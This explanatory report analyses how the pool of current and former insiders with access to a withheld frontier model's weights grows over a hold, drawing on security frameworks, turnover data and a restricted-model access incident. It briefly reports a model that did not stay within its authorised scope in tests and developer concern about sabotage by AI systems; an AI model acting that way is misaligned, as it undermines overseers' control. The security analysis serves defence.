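# How the pool of current and former insiders grows while a frontier AI model is withheld

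## What is a model hold, and who counts as an insider?

A model hold is a period in which an AI developer keeps a finished or partly trained model from general release while still storing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The term covers models that sit unused in encrypted storage, models that the developer's staff use every day, and models that a few chosen outside organisations may use. Holds matter mainly for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable AI systems of their time. A developer might hold such a model because it misbehaved in tests, its abilities would help criminals, or the safeguards are not ready. Throughout the hold, the developer has to trust a group of people with the weights, and the membership of that group changes over months and years.

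### Weights, copies and holds

Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, within a fixed structure, called the architecture, until the model performs well. A frontier model's weights are stored in files that run to terabytes. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused on the weights in its study *Securing AI Model Weights* because so much effort and money goes into producing them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who knows only the training method has to pay such costs again, whereas a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

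Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice a theft for some time, and noticing does not help much. The developer can close a customer's account or switch off a service on its own machines, but it cannot disable a file on somebody else's computers. Whoever has that file can copy it and run it without restrictions or monitoring. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

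Many developers guard the weights of released models too, since customers send their requests through an interface and never touch the files. Guarding the weights matters more during a hold because no outsiders, or only a chosen few, can lawfully use the model. A held model can also be isolated further because it doesn't have to serve the public, whereas RAND assumed models that customers need online at all times. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the AI company Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists storage in a single-purpose, isolated network as one possible stopgap for a model whose required protections are not ready. It lists deleting the weights, which would end the hold, as a last resort.

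Two cases from 2026 fit the definition. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group, though some people used it without authorisation. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Neither is a multi-year hold. As of 7 October 2026, OpenAI's decision had been public for nine days, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for at most about six months.

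Anthropic has moved on to stronger models. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), by August the company had two successors to Claude Mythos 5, and its staff were making heavy use of the more capable one, called Model 2. This is perhaps the better example of a hold in practice, because the public could not have the model while researchers used it to write software and automate engineering work. A developer that uses a withheld model this way gives up part of the advantage of isolating it.

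### Four groups of people around the weights

An insider is anyone an organisation has trusted with access to, or knowledge of, something it protects. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, and it covers people who could help a thief in very different ways.

Custodians can read, move or unlock the weights, alone or jointly with others. They include engineers who administer the storage and people who hold one of two keys. A custodian can give a buyer the copy itself or a share in unlocking it. What else the buyer needs depends on the developer's controls. If two authorised people must approve an action, a rule called dual authorisation, a lone custodian has to deceive or recruit a colleague. Someone also has to get several terabytes off the network without setting off an alarm, and RAND thought the size of frontier models made theft easier to monitor or prevent. The buyer then has to supply machines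 to run the model, which is probably the smallest obstacle for a large state.

Other people have no standing access but can obtain it on request. Anthropic's web page on the history of its policy lists a non-binding plan from October 2024 to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access (Anthropic, 2026). An applicant would need a justification, a hardware authentication device and an employee's approval. Someone in this position could contribute a plausible pretext and, if it worked, a period as a custodian. Before making the request, they would still lack the approval and any way to keep the request out of the logs. Temporary access reduces the number of custodians at any one moment, but not the number of people who have ever been custodians, which may well rise if successive grants go to different people.

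Other people never touch the weights but know where they are and who guards them, such as the technician who installed the racks, the manager who signs the access list, or the colleague at the next desk. They could save an intelligence service a long search by telling it which site and team to target, which custodian has debts or a grievance, and what the monitoring is set up to detect. The service would still need someone with access, or a way to break in. This information becomes outdated when the developer moves the files or changes the team, but people still have it after they leave, including custodians who lose their access when they resign.

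Knowledge of how the model was made is the most widely spread. RAND observed that many more people need the details of the architecture than need the weights, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers tuning efficiency, and that the architecture is small enough for a departing engineer to remember. Staff also know algorithmic insights, which are techniques or pieces of design knowledge that improve AI systems. With these, a rival could train a comparable model sooner, but it would still need computing power, data and staff. A thief who already had the weights would gain only help in running them.

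The cumulative pool is everyone who has had access to the withheld weights, or has known how to reach them, at any time since the hold began. It includes past and present custodians, people who could obtain access, and people who know where the weights are and who guards them. It excludes researchers who know only how the model was made, even if that knowledge would be valuable to a competitor.

### How RAND and Anthropic treat insiders

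RAND grades a developer's security on five levels, according to the attackers it could stop. At Security Level 1 a developer can probably stop amateurs, and at Level 2 professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort. Level 3 adds cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 adds most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, in practice the intelligence services of major states. At Security Level 5 (SL5) a developer could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft also proposes restrictions on some staff after they leave.

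Insiders thus appear at Level 3, beside criminal gangs. That level suits an employee who steals on their own initiative, but it fits much less well when a major intelligence service has recruited and equipped the employee, because the theft is then part of a Level 4 or 5 operation. The recruited employee is the greater concern for a model that a state badly wants.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, effective from 14 May 2025, included a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which required the company to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights. Employees were among the attackers in scope, but a footnote divided them by their access to systems that process the weights. Insiders who had persistent access or could request time-limited access posed "sophisticated insider risk", while those with neither kind of access posed "basic insider risk".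 Anthropic promised robust controls against the basic risk but put the sophisticated risk out of scope, along with insiders compromised by a state.

"Sophisticated" here refers to access rather than skill, so the term covers a junior engineer with access but not a veteran security expert without it. Custodians and people who can get access on request are sophisticated insiders, and everyone else in the company is a basic insider. The definitions fit former insiders badly. Read literally, they make a custodian who resigns a basic insider, or no insider at all, even though that person still remembers everything they learned in the job.

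Version 2.2 excluded more insiders than the previous version, which had excepted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained in the change log that the chemical, biological and nuclear danger from models at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That was likelier to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft, so the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. For models that could automate junior research work, the company worried mostly about sabotage by the AI systems themselves. These arguments are reasonable for the models they concern, but they apply poorly to a long hold. A developer that withholds a model for years presumably thinks its theft would matter a great deal, and the "relatively small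 number" covers only current employees, leaving out everyone who previously had the same access.

Even the number of current insiders depends on how "insider" is defined. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the word covers Anthropic's employees and at most its contractors. An Anthropic employee who replied to him took it to mean people with authorised access, including some at the cloud companies whose data centres run the models. Habryka estimated that this reading brought in 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. The employee did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders. Neither offered an access list. If Habryka's estimates are roughly right, the choice of definition alone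 changes the size of the pool by a factor of twenty or more, which is more than years of staff turnover usually would.

By version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had dropped the division into basic and sophisticated insiders. It commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections but does not restate which insiders they should stop. The strictest language concerns AI that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. At that point, Anthropic recommends that even malicious insiders with maximal access should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and that controls should bind employees and contractors up to and including the chief executive. The recommendation is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to promise that it will follow it alone. At that threshold,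 Anthropic's own plans include keeping central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic undertakes to share its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, where it previously shared them with all regular-clearance staff. It cites the company's continuing growth as a reason to compartmentalise the most sensitive information. The change limits who learns sensitive information. The policy mentions former employees only in a promise that non-disparagement agreements will not keep them from raising safety concerns in public. It contains no measure aimed at what they might pass on to a foreign service.

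### The size of the pool and the chance of theft

Access rules govern the people who have access now, but the claim examined here is about everyone who has had it since the hold began. That total can rise while the number of people with current access stays constant. Suppose a developer has forty custodians when the hold begins, and over the next year four leave and four newcomers replace them. There are still forty custodians at the end of the year, but forty-four people have had access during the hold. By definition, this total never falls while the hold lasts.

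The chance of theft depends not only on the size of the pool but also on what each person can still deliver, whether an intelligence service finds and persuades that person, and whether the developer notices in time. In an invented example, one current custodian has a 1 per cent chance of taking part in a successful theft during the hold, and a hundred former insiders each have a chance of one in 100,000. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one former insider takes part is about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the custodian's. If each of the same hundred people instead has a chance of one in 1,000, the combined figure rises to about 9.5 per cent, more than nine times the custodian's.

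## Why does the pool grow when the staff does not, and how fast?

When someone with access to the weights leaves and is replaced, the staff stays the same size, but the pool of current and former insiders grows by one. How much the pool grows in total depends on how many posts have access, how often they change hands and how long the model is withheld.

### The formula

Suppose a developer has N posts with access, a share *a* of those posts passes to a new person each year (the turnover rate), and the hold lasts T years. On the first day the pool contains N people. Each year brings *a*N newcomers, so T years bring *a*NT of them, and the cumulative pool is:

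N + *a*NT = N(1 + *a*T)

At an annual turnover rate of 10 per cent, the forty custodians in the earlier example grow to a pool of 80 current and former custodians after ten years. The rate can exceed 100 per cent, since a post can change hands more than once a year.

The pool grows by the same number every year because newcomers replace only people who leave the current staff, which stays at N. After T years there are *a*NT former insiders. They outnumber the current ones once the hold has lasted longer than 1/*a* years, which is also the average time a person spends in the post. That takes five years at a turnover rate of 20 per cent and two years at 50 per cent.

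All this assumes that no newcomer has had access before. If a share *r* of them have, the pool is N(1 + *a*(1 − *r*)T). When a duty rotates among the same dozen people, *r* is close to one and the pool almost stops growing, however often the duty changes hands. The formula also counts only people who have held a post, so it misses anyone who learns where the weights are without holding one.

### 250 posts and 740 people

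A hypothetical developer has 250 posts whose holders can access a withheld model or know how to reach it. Its own employees hold 50 of them. Each year 20 per cent of these employees leave the company and 25 per cent move to other work inside it, so 45 per cent of their posts turn over. Contractors and data-centre staff hold the other 200 posts, half of which turn over each year.

| Group | Posts | Yearly turnover | Newcomers in four years | People who have had access |
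|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 | 45% | 90 | 140 |
| Contractors and data-centre staff | 200 | 50% | 400 | 600 |
| Total | 250 | | 490 | 740 |

After four years, 740 people have had access, although no more than 250 had it at once. The contractor and data-centre posts supply 400 of the 490 newcomers, mostly because there are four times as many of these posts as employee posts, with nearly the same turnover rate. If the developer halved turnover in those 200 posts, the total would fall to 540, whereas halving it among the fifty employees would reduce the total only to 695. The formula may understate the value of keeping those employees, because it counts everyone equally, and an engineer who can copy the weights is a greater danger than a technician who knows which room they are stored in.

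The total also depends on how many incoming contractors are new to the site. Data-centre technicians may well return to a site where they have worked before. If 30 per cent of the incoming contractors had worked there before, the pool would be 620.

Of the 490 former insiders, 400 are contractors, 40 are employees who left the company directly from a post with access, and 50 are employees who moved to other work within the company. The fifty movers still have a manager, a salary and a company laptop, so the developer can question them, discipline them and monitor their accounts. It has much less influence over the other 440. If the movers quit at the same 20 per cent a year as their colleagues, about sixteen of the fifty will have left the company by the end of the fourth year.

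A headcount at the end of the four-year hold overstates how long former insiders have been exposed to foreign intelligence services, because their number climbs gradually from zero to 490. It averages 245 over the four years, which makes 980 person-years (a person-year is one person exposed for one year). The people in post account for 250 × 4 = 1,000. Former insiders are therefore two-thirds of the pool at that point but slightly less than half of the exposure so far. After eight years, former insiders account for 3,920 person-years and the people in post for 2,000. The number of former insiders rises in a straight line, but their accumulated exposure rises with the square of time, which is the main reason a long hold differs from a short one.

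The calculation so far assumes a constant number of posts. If the number changes, the pool equals the posts at the end plus everyone who has left, and the number who have left is *a* times the person-years spent in post. Suppose the number of employee posts rises steadily from 50 to 100 over the four years. The average is 75, which makes 300 person-years, and 45 per cent of 300 is 135 leavers. The employee part of the pool is then 235 people instead of 140. Of the extra 95, 50 come from filling the new posts and 45 from replacing people who leave them. Cutting posts slows later growth but does not shrink the pool.

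### A test on the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had very high turnover, and its managers recorded their hiring in detail. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, used a once-secret postwar report on its personnel to point out that the usual figure of about 125,000 workers is the peak, 125,310 in June 1944. By the end of 1946 the project had made around 610,000 hires, nearly five times the peak, and more than 560,000 people had left. Roughly four in five hires replaced somebody who had gone. The US National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* likewise puts employment over five years at more than 500,000.

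These totals reflect very high turnover. Monthly turnover among construction workers averaged 20 per cent at Hanford in Washington State, where the project made plutonium, and 17 per cent at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where it enriched uranium. Among the staff who ran the Oak Ridge plants, it was 6.6 per cent. People left Hanford because they or their families were ill, they had found another job, or they disliked the conditions. Only 2 per cent of those who resigned complained about wages.

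The simple formula gives a total of some 800,000 people if the project's peak workforce of 125,310 turns over at 17 per cent a month from the end of 1942 to August 1945, about 32 months. That total is too high because the workforce was near its peak for only part of the period. Wellerstein used a method closer to the formula for a changing workforce. He took the headcount month by month, assumed that the project replaced a constant share of its workers each month, and found that a share of 17 per cent roughly reproduced the recorded number of hires. He then removed everyone hired after August 1945 and arrived at about 485,000 people.

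This is a weaker test than it looks, since Wellerstein chose the 17 per cent to fit the total. The fitted rate does have some support, because it is close to the rates that the project's managers recorded for the two biggest construction forces. The wartime figure is less certain than the overall one. A reader objected that turnover probably rose after the war, which would make the earlier rate lower than the average. Wellerstein replied that the rate had varied a great deal, reaching about 42 per cent among Oak Ridge construction workers in late November 1945. He also acknowledged that the hires might not all be different people. A carpenter who quit Hanford and signed on again would count twice, as would the technician who returns to a data centre.

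Very few of these people could have given away the secret of the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, the vast majority did not know what the project was for. Wellerstein's chart puts the branch that included the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the weapon, at a couple of thousand people at most. The records therefore support the calculation of how the pool grows, but they do not show how many people knew the secret or how many betrayed it.

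The Oak Ridge operating staff are perhaps the closest match to data-centre staff. Their rate of 6.6 per cent a month comes to 79 per cent a year, well above the 50 per cent in the invented example. At that rate, the 200 contractor and data-centre posts would have involved about 830 people after four years, not 600. The comparison suggests that 50 per cent is not an absurdly high assumption for operating staff, although wartime Tennessee is a poor guide to a modern data centre.

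### Headcount and retention at AI companies

Real AI companies have been growing so fast that it is hard to find one with a staff of constant size. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which drew on the company's stock-market filing. Even if nobody had left, at least 4,360 of the 5,300, or 82 per cent, must have joined in those 21 months. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* put growth over the final year of that period at about 170 per cent. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people, that OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not verify this, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

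The best-known figures on retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through a database of some 650 million people. Its annual report on technology workers put Anthropic's retention at 80 per cent (SignalFire, 2025). TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains the measure as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. On that definition, Anthropic lost about 11 per cent of its staff a year. The other companies lost more, with OpenAI and Meta each losing nearly a fifth a year.

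Fortune (2025) applied the same 80 per cent to employees hired over the last two years. They would have been at the company for only about a year on average, so the implied yearly loss would be roughly double. TechRepublic's version is more specific and probably right, but it describes people who joined Anthropic when it was a small fraction of its present size. Nobody knows whether the thousands who have arrived since will stay as long.

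*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent data from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki compared arrivals with departures at each company and found that DeepMind had about twelve arrivals for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026.

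| Company | Kept after two years (SignalFire) | Implied yearly loss | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 | not given |

Zeki's two measures together give a rough check on SignalFire's. For every hundred researchers and engineers at OpenAI at the start of a year, there were about 97 more by the end. With 5.7 arrivals for each departure, the net gain is 4.7 people per departure, so about 21 people must have left. The workforce averaged a little over 140 during the year, so the yearly loss was around 14 per cent. The same calculation gives 4 or 5 per cent for Anthropic. These estimates are very rough because they mix growth since 2022 with arrivals and departures from 2025, but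 like SignalFire's figures, they indicate that OpenAI loses people considerably faster than Anthropic does. SignalFire (2026) also analysed a dozen large technology companies and found a yearly attrition rate of about 9 per cent for engineers, but gave no separate rates for AI developers.

On this evidence, the 20 per cent departure rate in the invented example is at the high end. Replacing it with Anthropic's 11 per cent would reduce the pool by only eighteen people, from 740 to 722.

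Anthropic has 22 arrivals for every departure, so the number of people who have ever worked there is rising very quickly. For now, nearly all of them are still inside. If hiring slowed while departures continued, former insiders would make up a growing share of the pool. DeepMind's ratio fell from twelve to two, which shows how quickly the balance can change.

Many of those who leave go straight to a competitor. Zeki found that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. In SignalFire's earlier data, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Such moves have already led to lawsuits. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in October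 2026 mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over confidential files that poached employees allegedly took, and a similar claim by Elon Musk's xAI against an engineer who went to OpenAI. A former insider at a rival is easy to find and has a professional reputation to protect, but keeps meeting people who want to know how the previous employer did things.

Moves within a company leave far less public trace, but there is some evidence from the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 2021 paper's 29 authors have since left, or about 11 per cent a year. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors in the preceding year. If that is right, more of them changed duties in one year than had left the company in five. The invented example's 25 per cent for internal moves may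 therefore be too low for a team whose project has finished.

### How many people can reach the weights?

None of these figures concerns the weights directly. No frontier developer appears to have published the number of people who can read or move its best model's weights, the annual turnover in those jobs, or the number of contractors who know where the files are. In the closest thing to an official description, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that many teams work on building a large model, which "results in many people with access to the model weights". "Many" could mean eighty or eight hundred, and Anthropic's phrase for employees who might be capable of stealing a model, a "relatively small number", is just as vague. The DeepMind paper proposes least privilege, which means giving people access only while they need it, and a dedicated team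 to monitor who has access and how they use it.

The passage does show that everyone who had access while building the model is a potential member of the pool on the day the hold starts, including those who lose access the following week. A developer that cuts access from 300 people to 30 at the start of a hold has 30 custodians and 270 recent former ones. The definition of the cumulative pool excludes those 270 if they lost access the day before the hold began, although they know as much as if they had lost it a day later. The formula therefore undercounts the pool for any hold that begins with a cut in access.

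Security staff are also part of the pool. A company can hardly protect its weights without them, but those who design the alarms know better than most how to avoid setting them off. In a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and runs the research group Palisade Research, recalled that Anthropic's security team that year consisted of him and one colleague, both part-time. By February 2024, the team had a few dozen people and expected to double.

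Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, according to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, known as a monorepo. In the past it had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and on Slack, its workplace chat system. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have given some protection, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

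OpenAI disputed part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate code stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain the model weights or other critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, reading the code does not make an engineer a custodian, but it may still put them in the pool. Code for training or running a model can reveal which systems load the weights and which services hold the keys, and therefore something about how to reach them. Whether OpenAI's monorepo contains such details is not public. If it does, the pool could be much larger than the group of custodians, since an access list for the weights might have dozens of names and one for the code might have thousands. People outside the company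 have had access too. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that three of its researchers broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and got into some internal systems, including the monorepo. Restricting the code now would limit what later arrivals can see, but people who left before the restrictions have already had broader access.

One source in the same investigation gave a rare figure for internal movement, saying that a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August 2026 to improve the company's security infrastructure. In the invented example, the same share takes a whole year to move internally. Not all of those engineers will have gained or lost access to weights, but the change presumably taught many people how OpenAI's defences work, and some of them will later move on.

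The estimates of Anthropic's insiders that Habryka discussed in 2025 are as good a guide as any to the pool's possible starting size. With turnover of 45 per cent a year, a pool would grow to 2.8 times its starting size in four years, from 50 people to 140 or from 2,500 to 7,000. Turnover data can narrow down that multiple, but only the developer can supply the starting number.

### Does a hold drive people away or keep them?

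The turnover rate may be different during a hold than in ordinary times. Nobody seems to have measured departures during a hold at an AI company. Some indirect evidence suggests a higher rate and some a lower one.

Some people leave because the technology frightens them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He had spent three years researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, initially at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He warned that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Coxon objected to the development of such systems and might have welcomed a decision to withhold one, although people sometimes have cases like his in mind when they predict that a dangerous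 model will provoke resignations. A hold could just as easily reassure worried staff as alarm them, depending on whether they think the company is being careful or hiding something.

Frustration is a more likely cause, because people who have spent two years on a model usually want the world to see it. DeepMind is a partial parallel. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo for some sensitive papers on generative AI. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the lab's balance of arrivals and departures worsened around the time the rules tightened. But current and former employees blamed large cash offers from rivals, low morale, irritation at Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Researchers who had come for open-ended science also disliked being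 told to build products. The embargo may have contributed, but Nolan's reporting is not enough to separate its effect from that of the other factors.

Payouts can make staff more or less likely to leave. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a buyback of about $4.66 billion of its own shares from selected holders, including current and former employees, according to IBTimes UK. People who have just become rich can afford to resign, although some will stay because they no longer need to leave to get at their money. A stock-market listing has a similar effect once staff can sell. Anthropic's planned restrictions let eligible holders sell up to 10 per cent of their covered shares on the first day of trading and a further 35 per cent after the company publishes its results for 2026. Because those restrictions apply to former as well as current employees, they delay the money but give staff little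 reason to stay.

Staff have a stronger reason to stay when leaving means forfeiting pay. Anthropic's outstanding share options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, but holders could already exercise only about $50.1 billion of them. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* put share-based compensation at nearly two-thirds of the company's personnel costs for the latest quarter. Anthropic also expects to spread the remaining cost of its restricted stock, which staff receive in stages, over about 2.1 years on average. If the company withheld a model for four years, much of that stock would be paid out before the model's release, so it would have to keep making new awards. Withholding its best product might also hurt the share price, which would make the awards less effective at keeping people. Staff also stay for reasons other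 than pay. Anthropic had the best retention in SignalFire's data even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match the largest offers from rivals.

Whether a hold raises or lowers the departure rate makes little difference to the size of the pool. If a hold raised the yearly rate among the fifty employees in the invented example from 20 to 30 per cent, twenty more people would pass through the group over four years, and the total would be 760 instead of 740. If it lowered the rate to 10 per cent, the total would be 720. The effect on risk could be larger, because the twenty extra people would be former custodians, and someone who resigns in anger over a cancelled release is a more promising contact for an intelligence service than someone who retires.

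How the developer uses the model probably matters more. The Manhattan Project lost over 10,000 workers in September 1945, as soon as the war was over, and an AI team can break up just as quickly when the developer stops using its model. Suppose the developer in the example does this and immediately moves thirty of the fifty employees to the model's successor without replacing them. The remaining twenty posts turn over at 45 per cent a year and bring in 36 newcomers in four years. By then 86 employees have had access, and 66 of them are former insiders. If researchers instead keep using the model every day, all fifty posts remain, and the employee part of the pool reaches 140.

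## How do contractors, outside evaluators and rotating duties widen the pool?

In the invented example, contractors and data-centre staff account for most of the growth from 250 people to 740. Many of them work for other companies, which decide whom to hire, how thoroughly to check them and when to replace them. A developer may know how many outside posts it relies on but not how many people have filled them. Outsiders also vary in how close they come to the weights.

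| Outside group | Closest access they usually have | Who vets them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and data-centre staff | Machines that hold the weights | The cloud or data-centre company |
| Maintenance vendors | The same machines, for the length of a repair | The vendor |
| Data contractors | Knowledge of the developer's systems | The contracting firm |
| Evaluation contractors and partner companies | The running model | Their own employer |
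| Government testers | The running model | Their government |
| Auditors | Internal documents, sometimes the running model | Their firm, which the developer chooses |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, the running model and perhaps the weights | Their organisation, and often the developer |

People who only send requests to the running model are not part of the cumulative pool, because they neither have the weights nor know how to reach them. They can still misuse the model. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model's outputs as assets worth protecting, since a rival can train an imitation on them.

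### Cloud staff and maintenance vendors

Developers rent many of their machines from cloud companies. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka inferred from the regions where customers could use Claude that Anthropic had sent its weights to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. A withheld model needs far fewer copies, but if the developer's own researchers use it on rented machines, staff at one or more cloud companies still work near the hardware that holds the weights.

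Encryption protects stored files better than it protects a model in use, because the chips have to work on decrypted numbers. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. A data-centre technician with no account on the developer's systems can therefore pose a theft risk, although the size of the files remains an obstacle.

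Maintenance vendors work on the same machines for shorter periods. Someone who replaces a failed part or repairs the cooling may be on site for an afternoon, and a different person may come next time. Each visitor learns little, but there will be many visits in a four-year hold. The SL5 draft would have a cleared employee escort every vendor through the most sensitive areas. An escort can stop a vendor from tampering with a machine, but the vendor will still learn where it is.

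### Do cloud employees count as insiders?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised a high level of protection against corporate espionage teams but excluded sophisticated insiders. Anthropic adopted it in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Whether Anthropic was keeping its promise depended partly on whether cloud providers' employees counted as sophisticated insiders or as part of corporate espionage teams.

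Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably falling short because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which might spy on a rival, run data centres that hold Claude's weights. If a senior executive at one of them backed a theft, the company's espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and he thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He put the chance that one of the three had such a team at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. He didn't consider the arrangement especially reckless, but he objected that it did not match what Anthropic had promised.

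Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else, but that he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky counted anyone with authorised access as an insider. He agreed that the threat was out of scope and doubted that these companies had teams that stole from their partners. He also argued that a developer has selfish reasons to keep its group of insiders small and well vetted.

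Karnofsky read the policy more narrowly than it was worded. The policy referred to access to systems that process the weights, which a data-centre manager has, but Karnofsky had in mind authorised access to the weights themselves, which the manager probably lacks. He acknowledged not knowing why the policy had the broader wording. Habryka answered that his objection applied again under the narrower reading, because the manager was once more among the threats that Anthropic had promised to stop. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but he was not confident.

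Whether Anthropic kept its promise depends on how well its partners' machines are protected from the partners' own staff, and neither side offered evidence on that. A technician who knows which racks run a withheld model still belongs to the cumulative pool, even if the developer's policy calls that person a supplier. Karnofsky's point about vetting applies only partly here, because Anthropic can limit how many people it authorises, but the cloud company decides who may enter the building.

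### Contractors and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Contractors who prepare training data or test models usually get less access than cloud staff, but one apparently played a part in the best-known case of unauthorised access to a restricted model. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and about forty other organisations could use it for defensive work. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private chat channel had been using the model since the day it was announced.

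Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. A week later, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, cited public reports of three unauthorised users. By then Anthropic had reported revoking the access and having no other concerns about access control.

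The rest, including the date of first use and the contractor's role, comes from Bloomberg's sources. They said one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. That member apparently helped the others get in. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, the group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are strong evidence that they could use the model but weaker evidence of how they got access.

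Nobody reported a theft of the weights, although that headline describes the incident as a leak. The group sent requests to a model on machines that other people controlled, so Anthropic could revoke the access. The incident is relevant to the pool because, if Bloomberg's account is right, information from one outside company became useful when combined with a person at another. A developer that assesses its suppliers one at a time could easily miss such a combination.

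David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that this made a leak almost inevitable. He had no count, but the number is plausible, since fifty organisations with forty users each would make 2,000. Lindner also claimed that China must already have breached the model if a random online group could. That was a guess, and even if true, it would not show that anyone had stolen the weights.

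### Government testers and auditors

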